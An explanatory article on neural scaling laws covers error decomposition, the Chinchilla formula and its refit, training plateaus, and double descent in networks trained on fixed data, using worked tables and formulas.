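# Do larger neural networks keep improving? Scaling laws, error floors and optimisation difficulties

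## What a curve of error against network size can show

Neural scaling is the study of how a neural network's error changes as the network grows. On a given task, larger networks usually reach lower error than smaller ones, and the improvement is often regular enough for researchers to fit a formula to it. In some experiments, however, error falls with size at first, then levels off or rises, and the largest networks never settle at a low error during training. The cause could be the size of the networks or the way they were trained.

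### Networks and training

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a number called its bias, and applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the total. One common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero when the total is negative and the total itself otherwise. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and their number, N, is the usual measure of the network's size.

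Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, used networks with 20 inputs, one hidden layer of 10 units and a single output. Each of the 10 units has 20 weights and a bias, and the output has 10 weights and a bias, which makes 21 × 10 + 11 = 221 parameters. Widening the hidden layer to 50 units brings the total to 1,101.

Training starts from random parameters and changes them so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the correct answers on a set of training examples. The average squared difference is a common choice. The standard method is gradient descent. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would change if that weight moved a little, and then each weight takes a small step downhill:

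new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The factor η is the learning rate, a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that the experimenter picks before training begins. Training is slow if η is too small, and the steps overshoot if it is too large. Most experimenters compute the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, because using all of them would be slow.

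Training error is measured on the examples used to fit the network, and test error on examples held back. People care about test error because they need predictions for cases where they don't already know the answer.

### The two plots

A plot of error against network size has one dot per network, with parameter count on the horizontal axis and final test error on the vertical axis, usually on logarithmic scales. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) includes such a plot for language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode vocabulary and position, and the dots fell steadily with no bend at the upper end. In *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, Luke Metz trained image classifiers of increasing width, and their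 losses lay close to a straight line across more than a hundredfold range. But a further model, a little over ten times wider, had a loss far above the line, which Metz traced to the learning rate.

The second plot shows loss against the number of training steps, with one curve for each size of network. In the runs that Kaplan and colleagues plotted, larger models reached any given loss in fewer steps. With well-chosen settings, the curves also share a shape. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each language model's loss by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed, and the curves for different sizes fell on top of one another. In one run, of a model with 1.8 billion parameters, drift from the common curve revealed a numerical fault well before the raw loss began to rise.

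In the disputed pattern, the dots on the plot against size fall and then level off or rise. On the plot against steps, the small networks' curves drop and settle, while those of the largest stay high, fluctuate, or are still falling when training ends. Chaudhry (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Pathologies of Single-Layer PINNs*, reports a recent case of the pattern on the plot against size. Chaudhry varied the width of physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which are trained to satisfy a differential equation by penalising violations of it, from 16 units to 1,024. On three nonlinear equations, error rose with width for networks of ReLU units, though only slightly on one equation. On the same equations, width made no reliable difference for networks with a smoother activation.

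### Four sources of test error

A dot on the plot against size is a sum. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split it by placing reference predictors between the best conceivable one and the one that training delivers. Write E(f) for the expected error of a predictor f on new data, and consider

- f\*, the best predictor of any kind,
- f_F, the best predictor among all networks of the chosen size,
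- f_n, the network of that size with the lowest error on the n training examples,
- f̃, the network that training actually returned.

Then

E(f̃) = E(f\*) + [E(f_F) − E(f\*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f̃) − E(f_n)]

since everything on the right cancels except E(f̃). The term E(f\*) is the irreducible error. It exists because the targets are partly random given the inputs: no model can always name the next word of a sentence, because people finish the same sentence in different ways. The first bracket is the approximation error, the shortfall due to what networks of this size can represent. The second is the estimation error, which comes from having finite data, so that the network that best fits the sample is not the one that is best in general. The last is the optimisation error, the cost of training that missed the best-fitting weights.

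Increasing a network's size does not change the irreducible error, and it can lower the approximation error but not raise it. In Bottou and Bousquet's classical account, estimation error rises with size, although it often does not in networks large enough to fit every training example exactly. Their table of typical effects lists no direction for optimisation error. So when a curve turns upward with the data held fixed, the rise could come from estimation or optimisation error, and theory this general is not enough to determine which.

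Their last bracket can be negative, because a network that fits the sample slightly less well sometimes predicts new data better. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines optimisation error on the training examples, as the training error reached minus the lowest training error that any weights could reach. This difference cannot be negative, and an experimenter can put bounds on it.

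Language-model researchers often use a coarser split. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) keeps the irreducible part, which it identifies with the entropy of natural text, and the approximation part. It merges the effects of finite data and unfinished training into a single term, which it assumes depends only on the amount of data. A fitted curve of this form must fall as N increases. It can describe networks that train well at every size, but it has no term for the extra error that would appear if larger networks became harder to train.

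### Why a larger network can copy a smaller one

A network with 50 units in its hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can exactly reproduce a trained network with 10. Ten of its units take the trained weights, and the outgoing weights of the other 40 are set to zero. Jiao and colleagues use this padding with zeros to treat narrow networks as special cases of wide ones. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) applies the same idea in a working method for enlarging trained networks. It widens a layer by duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, and deepens a network by inserting a layer that passes its input through unchanged. The inserted layer works exactly with ReLU, whose outputs are never negative and so are unchanged by a second ReLU, but not with the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped activation that alters its input.

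Suppose the small network ended training with a training error of e. Some setting of the large network's weights also gives e, so the lowest training error the large network can reach is e or less. If the large network ended training at a higher error, e′, its optimisation error is at least e′ − e, and we can calculate this bound without knowing its true minimum.

The argument holds only if both networks have the same training examples and the same loss, and the larger contains the smaller, which a deeper but narrower network in general does not. It also shows only that good weights exist, not that gradient descent will reach them from a random start. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) applied the argument to a 56-layer image classifier that had a higher training error than a 20-layer one. They concluded that their training methods either could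 not find weights as good as those copied from the smaller network or could not do so in feasible time. The final error alone does not distinguish between these two failures.

Chen and colleagues tested this copying experimentally. They trained an image classifier with 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, then widened it to full size by duplication. With further training, the widened network reached the same final accuracy as a full-size network trained from random weights, but sooner.

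### Reading training error against test error

The numbers in this example are invented. Two laboratories each train three networks of the same kind, on the same amount of data, and publish identical test errors.

| Network | Parameters | Test error, both labs | Training error, Lab A | Training error, Lab B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
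| Large | 100,000 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

On the plot of test error against size the two labs are indistinguishable. Both show networks getting worse as they grow.

In Lab A the large network fits its training examples almost perfectly. Training error cannot go below zero, so the optimisation error is at most 0.02, far too small to explain the rise of 0.09 in test error. Lack of capacity cannot explain it either, since the large network could have computed the same function as the small one. The gap between training and test error has grown from 0.04 to 0.31 because the large network has overfitted, matching accidents of the sample that do not recur in new data. More data would be the natural remedy, and a better optimiser might well not reduce the test error.

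In Lab B the gap stays at 0.04 for all three networks, so overfitting cannot account for the rise. Some setting of the large network's weights would have given a training error of 0.20, but it ended at 0.29. At least 0.09 of its training error is therefore optimisation error, and more if the small network also fell short of its own best. The table doesn't show why the large network fell short. It might have been stuck in a poor local minimum (a weight setting that no small change improves), had the wrong learning rate for its size, or needed more training steps.

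A flat curve is harder to interpret than a rising one. If all three training errors had been 0.20, the copying argument would not have applied, because no network would have done worse than a smaller one. But if a network has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, a training error stuck well above zero again means that training fell short.

Lawrence and colleagues trained networks on correct answers generated by a random network with 10 hidden units, so any network with 10 or more could in principle fit them perfectly. After 500,000 updates none had, so all of their remaining training error was optimisation error. With 2,000 training examples and ten random starts at each size, networks with 40 hidden units had the lowest average error in both training and testing. The 10-unit networks did worse than the larger ones, although they had enough capacity for the task. The falling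 part of a curve can therefore also be misread, because extra units can lower the error by making a network easier to train.

Comparing training and test error is less useful when each example enters training only once, as is roughly the case for many large language models. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the smoothed training loss in that situation as an unbiased estimate of the test loss. Without a gap between the two, the Lab A pattern cannot appear, and the evidence has to come from the training curves.

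### Floors, plateaus and runs that stopped early

An error floor is a level below which adding parameters does not reduce test error. A training plateau is a stretch of a single run in which the loss barely moves. The two are easy to confuse because both look like a flat line, but the floor appears on a plot of error against network size and the plateau on a plot of loss against training steps.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) give a clear example of a plateau that is not an error floor. They trained a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the kind of network used in today's language models, to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. The loss hardly changed between about steps 50 and 150, then dropped abruptly to its optimal value. Measurements inside the network showed that the weights that determine which inputs are combined had been improving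 throughout the plateau. Anyone who had stopped training at step 150 would have recorded a high final error and might have blamed the network's size.

For the same reason, a flat curve is weak evidence that a run has converged, meaning that further training would not change the loss. A curve also flattens at a temporary plateau, and at the end of any run in which the experimenter shrinks the learning rate to zero, because the weights then stop changing whether or not further training could lower the loss. Course material from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, describes convergence as the point where the curves level off, which is a fair first description but does not exclude these cases. Bergsma and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2, a family of language models, reported no sign of saturation in their training curves, and that it is unclear how one would recognise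 saturation.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best use of a fixed amount of computation is to train a very large model and stop "significantly short of convergence". A large network whose loss is still falling at the last step may therefore have been stopped there on purpose. But this practice can by itself bend the curve of error against size. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine computing budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. The larger models got fewer training tokens because each token takes more computation in a larger model. At every budget, the final loss fell as parameter count grew, reached a minimum and then rose. The disputed pattern has the same shape, and shorter training runs can produce it without any defect in the large networks. Before calling such a rise a floor, an experimenter would have to train the largest networks for longer and see whether their error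 falls.

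## The power law by which larger networks improve

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of networks already trained and then use to predict the results of larger ones. The prediction gives them a basis for judging whether a large network's error is too high. Most scaling laws are power laws, in which error is proportional to N^(−a), where N is the number of parameters and a is the scaling exponent. Each doubling of N multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−a), so a plot of error against N on logarithmic axes is a straight line. Halving the error takes four times as many parameters if the exponent is 0.5, but about 9,000 times as many if it is 0.076, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured for language models.

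### Measurements from 2017 to 2022

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, used roughly 50 years of processor time to measure how test error falls as training data grows in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they trained networks on subsets of the data whose sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude, and searched for the best network for each subset. Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four fields. The exponents ranged from about 0.07 for language modelling to 0.35 for image classification, below the 0.5 or 1 that most theory had predicted. Better architectures reduced the error but did not change the exponent, and two quite different kinds of language model had almost exactly the same exponent.

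They also trained speech recognisers of fixed size on growing amounts of data. One with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, because they had too few parameters to reduce the error further.

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) studied the opposite case, a growing network on fixed data, in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*. They varied both network size and the amount of data on six image and three text datasets, shrinking the networks by factors of 4,000 or more and the data by factors of 32 or 64. For a given amount of data, error fell as a power of network size and then settled at a level that depended on the data. They modelled error as a function of network size and data with a sum of two power laws and a constant, which became the usual form. On some datasets, however, error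 eventually rose with network size.

Kaplan and colleagues extended the measurements to transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and to datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. Their formula for parameters alone, L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, has no constant term, so it falls towards zero as N grows, but they noted that the real curve must flatten before then. Loss also stopped improving with N in their experiments when the dataset was small and fixed. They estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty.

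Hoffmann and colleagues then trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, and trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on that principle. Their exponents, about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, are far larger than Kaplan's, in large part because Kaplan's describe the fall of the whole loss and Hoffmann's describe only the part above an irreducible constant.

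### The formula and its constants

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss on unseen text, also known as log-perplexity. For each prediction, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and L is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

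E is the irreducible error, A/N^a is the approximation error of a network with N parameters, and B/D^b is the combined error from finite data and unfinished training. The constants A and B set how large the last two terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink.

Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these values did not fit the experiments. They recovered 240 of the original results from a scatter plot by reading the position and colour of each dot, and their own fit to those results was

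L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Two mistakes explained the mismatch. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their fitting program had also stopped too early, because they had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. The original constants imply that training on about 70 tokens per parameter makes the best use of computation. The refit implies about 20, which is the ratio used for Chinchilla and agrees with the two other methods in Hoffmann's paper.

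The refitted constants are still uncertain, especially B, which has a value of 2,085 and a standard error of 1,293. They are also specific to one collection of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to runs on C4, another collection of web text, and its values work out to E = 1.87, A = 521 and B = 1,488, with both exponents at 0.353.

### What happens when only the network grows

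Suppose someone trains ever larger models on the same 100 billion tokens. With the refitted constants, the data term is 2085.43/(10^11)^0.3658 = 0.197 for every model, and only the parameter term changes.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Parameter term | Predicted loss | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 100 | 0.357 | 2.372 | |
| 10 billion | 10 | 0.160 | 2.175 | 0.197 |
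| 100 billion | 1 | 0.072 | 2.087 | 0.088 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.032 | 2.047 | 0.040 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 2.015 | 0.032 |

Each tenfold increase in size removes 55% of the remaining parameter term, so the gains shrink by more than half from one row to the next. The curve flattens towards an error floor of E + B/D^b = 2.015, which adding parameters cannot lower. This floor does not reflect a failure of training, because the calculation assumes that every network in the table does as well as the formula allows on 100 billion tokens.

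More data lowers the floor, to 1.902 with 1 trillion tokens. With that much data, a model with 100 billion parameters would reach a loss of 1.974. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so that model would take as much computation as the table's 1-trillion-parameter model, which reaches only 2.047.

The best split of a budget C follows from the same formula, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out. Substituting D = C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

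aA/N^a = bB/D^b

The two exponents are nearly equal, so at the best split the parameter and data terms are nearly equal too, and N and D should grow at nearly the same rate. For 100 billion tokens, the condition gives about 4.8 billion parameters, or 21 tokens per parameter. All the models below the first row of the table are larger than that, and the money spent on enlarging them would have helped more if spent on data.

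The lower rows are extrapolations, since the largest model in Hoffmann's experiments had about 16 billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter, under 0.4, out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. Some of these runs had losses up to 70% higher than models trained with similar computation, and they could not say why. A real model like the one in the 1-trillion row, with 0.1 tokens per parameter, might therefore end well above the predicted loss of 2.047.

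### Why error might fall as a power of size

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguish two situations. In the one they call variance-limited, either the data or the network is fixed and the other becomes very large. As a network trained on a fixed dataset gets wider, its predictions approach those of an infinitely wide network. At finite width, they differ from that limit by random amounts that depend on the starting weights. The variance of these differences falls in proportion to 1/width, and so does the extra loss. The exponent in width is therefore 1 whatever the task. Parameter count N grows roughly as the square of width, so the exponent in N is about 0.5. These exponents apply as the loss nears the floor set by the data.

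In the other situation, called resolution-limited, the exponent depends on the data. One resource is effectively unlimited, and the other is small enough to limit the network's performance. Suppose that each input consists of many numbers but the inputs vary in only d independent ways, so that they lie on a d-dimensional surface. The network in effect divides this surface into regions and fits a simple function in each. Halving the width of the regions in every direction requires 2^d times as many regions, which is four times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. If the number of regions grows in proportion to N, their width s shrinks as N^(−1/d). A straight-line fit within a region has an error of about s², and a squared-error loss of about s⁴, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

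To test this, Bahri and colleagues trained networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks whose inputs had a known dimension d. The exponents for dataset size were close to 4/d. The relation was less clear on standard image datasets, where the dimension has to be estimated. Changing the input images or adding noise to them strongly affected the exponent, while merging the categories into broader ones had no effect.

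The theory is hard to check for language because it is unclear which exponent it should explain. Taken literally, it implies that text has about 53 dimensions if the exponent is Kaplan's 0.076, and about 12 if it is the refitted Chinchilla value of 0.348. Much of that gap comes from whether the formula includes the constant E.

A newer account, *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), derives the power law from how often patterns occur. It treats a task as an endless list of separate patterns, the k-th most common of which occurs with a frequency proportional to k^(−α), where α is greater than 1. Word frequencies roughly follow such a rule, known as Zipf's law. The paper assumes that networks learn common patterns before rare ones, and that N parameters suffice for the N^γ most common, where γ is at most 1. The remaining loss is the combined frequency of the unlearned patterns.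 Adding up k^(−α) over these patterns gives a total proportional to N^(−γ(α−1)), which is a power law.

The argument for data is similar. The k-th pattern appears about D × k^(−α) times in D examples. That number drops below one at around k = D^(1/α), and a network cannot learn a pattern missing from its training data. The loss from the missing patterns falls as D^(−(α−1)/α). Values of α near 1.58 and γ near 0.60 reproduce the refitted Chinchilla exponents, but matching two exponents with two adjustable numbers does not test the theory.

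Zou and colleagues also replace the sum in the scaling formula with a maximum, so that the scarcest resource alone sets the loss above E. If a network grew while its data stayed fixed, its loss would then follow the power law in network size until data became the bottleneck, and then stop falling. With the sum, the loss approaches the same floor gradually. Training time can also be the bottleneck, since rare patterns take longest to learn.

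*Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) also traces the exponent to the data. It derives a smaller exponent for more redundant data in kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts from similarity to known examples and that very wide networks can approximate. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews this literature and calls the statistical structure of data a leading hypothesis. It adds that exponents can change with how the data are prepared and with whether the network's internal features adapt during training.

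### The conditions behind the fits

Most of these measurements and theories take successful training for granted. Kaplan's law for parameters applies to networks trained to near convergence on plenty of data. For shorter runs Kaplan and colleagues fitted a different formula,

L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (2,100/S)^0.76

where N_c is a constant and S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size. The second term is the price of stopping early. It comes to 0.31 after 10,000 steps and 0.03 after 250,000, however large the network. A series of growing networks that all train for 10,000 steps would therefore flatten out too.

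Training settings also affect how well the power law fits. Hestness and colleagues found that their largest models had higher error than the power law predicted, and that larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap. They recommended treating any departure from the power law as a sign that something needs debugging. Rosenfeld and colleagues got good fits with all such settings fixed, so retuning is not always necessary over the range they covered.

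The power law also depends on which runs are used to fit it, though this condition is less visible. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their formula for training steps to stable runs, and Besiroglu and colleagues excluded their five outliers. Both choices are reasonable for describing what successful training achieves, but they make the fitted laws weak evidence that training will succeed at the next larger size.

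### Bends in the line and doubts about the fit

A single power law has one exponent for all sizes, and real curves sometimes bend. Kaplan's plot of loss against computation has a visible lump where the best network changes from one layer to two, and the fit omits the one-layer networks. A broken power law allows for such changes. With one bend, at size N₀, it can be written

error = E + c × N^(−a₁) × [1 + (N/N₀)^(1/f)]^(−f(a₂ − a₁))

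Well below N₀, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is a₁. Well above N₀, the exponent is a₂, and f sets how gradual the change from a₁ to a₂ is. If a₂ is zero, error levels off above E, or at E itself if c is zero. If a₂ is negative, error rises with size. The formula can describe the disputed pattern, which the Chinchilla formula cannot.

That flexibility requires three more constants for every bend. It also does little to improve prediction, because results from networks much smaller than N₀ contain almost no information about a₂. Someone who has trained only networks that fall on the straight part of a curve cannot rule out a bend at larger sizes.

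Even without bends, the constants are less certain than they look. The usual fitting procedure starts a search from each point on a grid of guesses and keeps the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied it to four published sets of runs, then looked for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training budget, the computation needed to reach a given loss differed between fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this spread arose because the usual procedure missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. Better searching does not always remove it, though, since two fits to an artificial dataset still differed about 75-fold when both were within 1% of the best possible.

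Lavie and colleagues go further and say that the power-law form itself may be an artefact of fits that allow too few alternatives.

The main reply is that the curve has often closely predicted the errors of larger runs that were left out of the fit. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted their formula to networks of at most one-sixteenth of full size, trained on at most one-eighth of the data, then used it to predict the errors of all the larger combinations. The average deviation was 4.5% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 0.5% on a body of Wikipedia text. Kaplan's trend roughly continued when OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as any model in the original fit. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same form of curve to models that generate text by a different process from predicting the next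 token. It found similar exponents, although these models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data for the best result.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on Hoffmann's own data. The formula described the runs well when it was fitted to all of them, but when it was fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones became less accurate as the gap in computation widened.

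Because the curves are so flat, fits can predict loss well and still disagree widely about computation. Hoffmann's unrounded constants give losses of 2.355, 2.160, 2.071 and 2.030 for the four finite models in the table, all within 0.02 of the refit, even though the two values of B differ fivefold. But at 100 billion parameters, lowering the loss by 0.02 takes about two and a half times as many parameters, so a tiny error in predicted loss becomes a large error in the size needed to reach it. The loss is the more useful quantity for judging whether a large network has trained properly. A final loss 0.02 above the curve could easily come from the choice of constants, but an excess of several tenths would be hard to attribute to the fit.

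## When more parameters meet a fixed amount of data

When the amount of data is fixed, the Chinchilla formula predicts that loss flattens as parameters are added but never rises. In practice, test error sometimes rises as networks grow on the same data, even when the larger networks fit their training examples almost perfectly. Statisticians already knew this effect from much simpler models, and explained it by splitting test error into bias and variance.

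### Bias and variance

Imagine that many people each collect a training set of the same size from the same source, and each train the same kind of model. Their predictions for any one input will differ. Bias is the distance from the average prediction to the best possible one. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual predictions from their own average. For squared error,

expected test error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

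A straight line fitted to curved data has high bias because it misses the curve no matter which sample is used. It has low variance because a new sample barely changes it. A very flexible curve has low bias and high variance. In the classical account, adding parameters at first mostly reduces bias and later mostly increases variance, so test error follows a U-shaped curve.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, illustrate this with noisy points from a cubic curve. A straight line misses many of the points, and a cubic fits them well. At higher degrees the predictions get worse, and they are terrible once the polynomial has just enough freedom to pass through every point. At degree 1,000, many polynomials pass through all the points, and the one that gradient descent found stayed close to the original cubic.

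A reader objected that this result depended on the scaling chosen for the polynomial's building blocks, which made gradient descent favour low degrees. With the reader's scaling, a polynomial of very high degree reached the points through narrow spikes. It still had a much lower test error than one of degree 20, because it was fairly smooth between the spikes.

### Why error peaks and then falls again

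In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) described the whole pattern as a single curve, which they called double descent. Test error falls, rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit every training example, and then falls again. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the observation to the physicist Manfred Opper, at least three decades earlier, and notes that linear models show it too.

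In one of Belkin's experiments, a network with a random, fixed first layer learned to classify 10,000 handwritten digits. Its error peaked at 10,000 features, one per example, where it did no better than guessing. With more features, its error fell below the lowest point of the U. Another experiment trained both layers of an ordinary network on 4,000 digits. The threshold came at about 40,000 parameters (4,000 examples times ten outputs), which corresponds to a hidden layer of only about 50 units.

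Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derived the peak for a linear model with N weights and n training examples, whose targets follow a linear rule plus random noise of variance σ². The training inputs vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Let λ be the amount of variation along one direction. If the weights start at zero, the expected squared error of the weight for that direction after training for a time t is

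s² e^(−2λt/τ) + (σ²/λ) × (1 − e^(−λt/τ))²

where s² is the variance of the true weight and τ is a constant that shrinks as the learning rate grows. The first term is the part of the rule that training has not yet captured, and it decays to zero. The second is the noise that the model has fitted, and it grows towards σ²/λ. When λ is tiny, the examples carry very little information about that weight, and fitting them exactly multiplies the noise enormously.

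For random inputs in many dimensions, the smallest λ above zero is about (√(n/N) − 1)². With four examples per weight, it equals 1, and the noise is not amplified. With 1.2 examples per weight, it is about 0.009, which amplifies the noise 110-fold, and with equal numbers of examples and weights, it reaches zero. With four weights per example, it rises back to 0.25, and the noise is amplified at most fourfold. Three-quarters of the directions then have a λ of exactly zero, so training never changes the weights along them and adds no noise there.

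The second term is proportional to σ², so label noise (random errors in the training targets) raises the peak. Noise-free data can also produce a peak if the model cannot express the true rule, because the part of the rule it cannot express acts like noise.

Past the threshold, many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, and the outcome depends on which one training finds. Gradient descent from small starting weights tends to find solutions with small weights overall, which give smoother functions. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with 40 random ReLU features and then with 4,000. The overall size of the weights, suitably scaled, fell from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve became visibly smoother.

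Double descent is therefore compatible with the bias-variance formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the classical account wrongly assumed that variance always grows with model size. Variance can rise sharply near the threshold and shrink beyond it, though larger models are not guaranteed to predict better. The mathematics is complete only for linear and similar models. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), deep networks still lack a full theory.

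### Double descent in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), the paper behind the blog post, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same curve in the standard networks of the time. They varied the width of two image classifiers, the 18-layer ResNet-18 and a five-layer network, and of a six-layer transformer for translation. The image data were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. To add label noise, they gave each training image a random label with a probability of 5% to 20% and kept that label throughout training. They trained the ResNets for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data), long enough for the wider ones to reach almost zero training error.

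With 15% label noise on CIFAR-10, test error fell, rose and fell again as networks got wider, peaking at the threshold where training error first approached zero. With clean labels, test error on CIFAR-10 only levelled off temporarily near the threshold. On CIFAR-100 and in translation, test error peaked even without added noise. Changes that made the training set harder to fit, such as more examples or noisier labels, moved the peak to larger networks.

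In translation, increasing the training set from 4,000 sentence pairs to 18,000 generally lowered the curve, but it also moved the peak to larger models. As a result, some models of intermediate size did worse when trained on the larger set.

They also combined the predictions of networks in groups of five by voting. Averaging reduces variance but not bias, so if variance causes the peak, voting should help most near the threshold, and it did.

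To predict where the peak falls, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches near-zero training error. Longer training increases this number, so a single large network can pass through the peak during training, with its test error falling, rising and falling again. If a series of networks ends near the peak, test error will rise with size, but a still larger network, or longer training of the largest one, might lower it.

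Early stopping, which halts training when error on held-out examples is lowest, usually removes the peak because the network never fits all the noise. In the linear model, the directions with the smallest λ amplify noise most but are also the slowest to learn, so stopping early leaves most of their noise unfitted. However, the ResNets on CIFAR-100 showed double descent even when training stopped at the best moment. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that practices like early stopping may explain why double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models.

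The other common remedy is regularisation, which discourages complicated fits. Its usual forms are an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proved that test error in certain linear models never rises with size if the penalty is optimal for each size. Tuning the penalty also reduced double descent in neural networks. An untuned penalty may only move the peak. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), where networks learned arithmetic from data with some wrong answers, more weight decay shifted the interpolation threshold to larger networks.

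### Language models that reread the same text

A language model that sees each token once has little opportunity to overfit. But computing power is growing faster than the supply of good text, so developers increasingly train for several epochs. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how low the loss can go if the amount of text is fixed and computation is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text and models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The largest had seven parameters per token, 140 times the ratio that the Chinchilla rule recommends.

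They first kept weight decay at its usual value of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. Loss barely improved with size, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. More epochs did not help either, because beyond a point loss on unseen text rose while training loss kept falling.

They then tuned weight decay too, separately for each model size. The best values were far higher than usual, reaching 3.2 for the two largest models, which is 32 times the standard setting. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 3.2 shrinks every weight by about 0.3% per step. With these settings, each increase in model size lowered the loss.

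| Parameters | Epochs at weight decay 0.1 | Benchmark accuracy | Best weight decay | Epochs | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 54.4% | 0.8 | 16 | 55.1% |
| 300 million | 8 | 55.3% | 1.6 | 16 | 58.4% |
| 600 million | 4 | 53.4% | 3.2 | 8 | 60.0% |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 54.1% | 3.2 | 8 | 60.7% |

The accuracies are averages over three sets of multiple-choice questions, with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Making the model nine times larger did not measurably improve accuracy with the usual weight decay, but improved it by more than five points when weight decay was tuned.

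The fitted law for the tuned models was

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

with N in billions of parameters. The estimated floor of 3.43 compares with about 3.75 for the best result at customary weight decay. The exponent is about three times Chinchilla's, so the gains come quickly and run out quickly. At 1.4 billion parameters, the formula leaves less than 0.04 to gain from any further growth.

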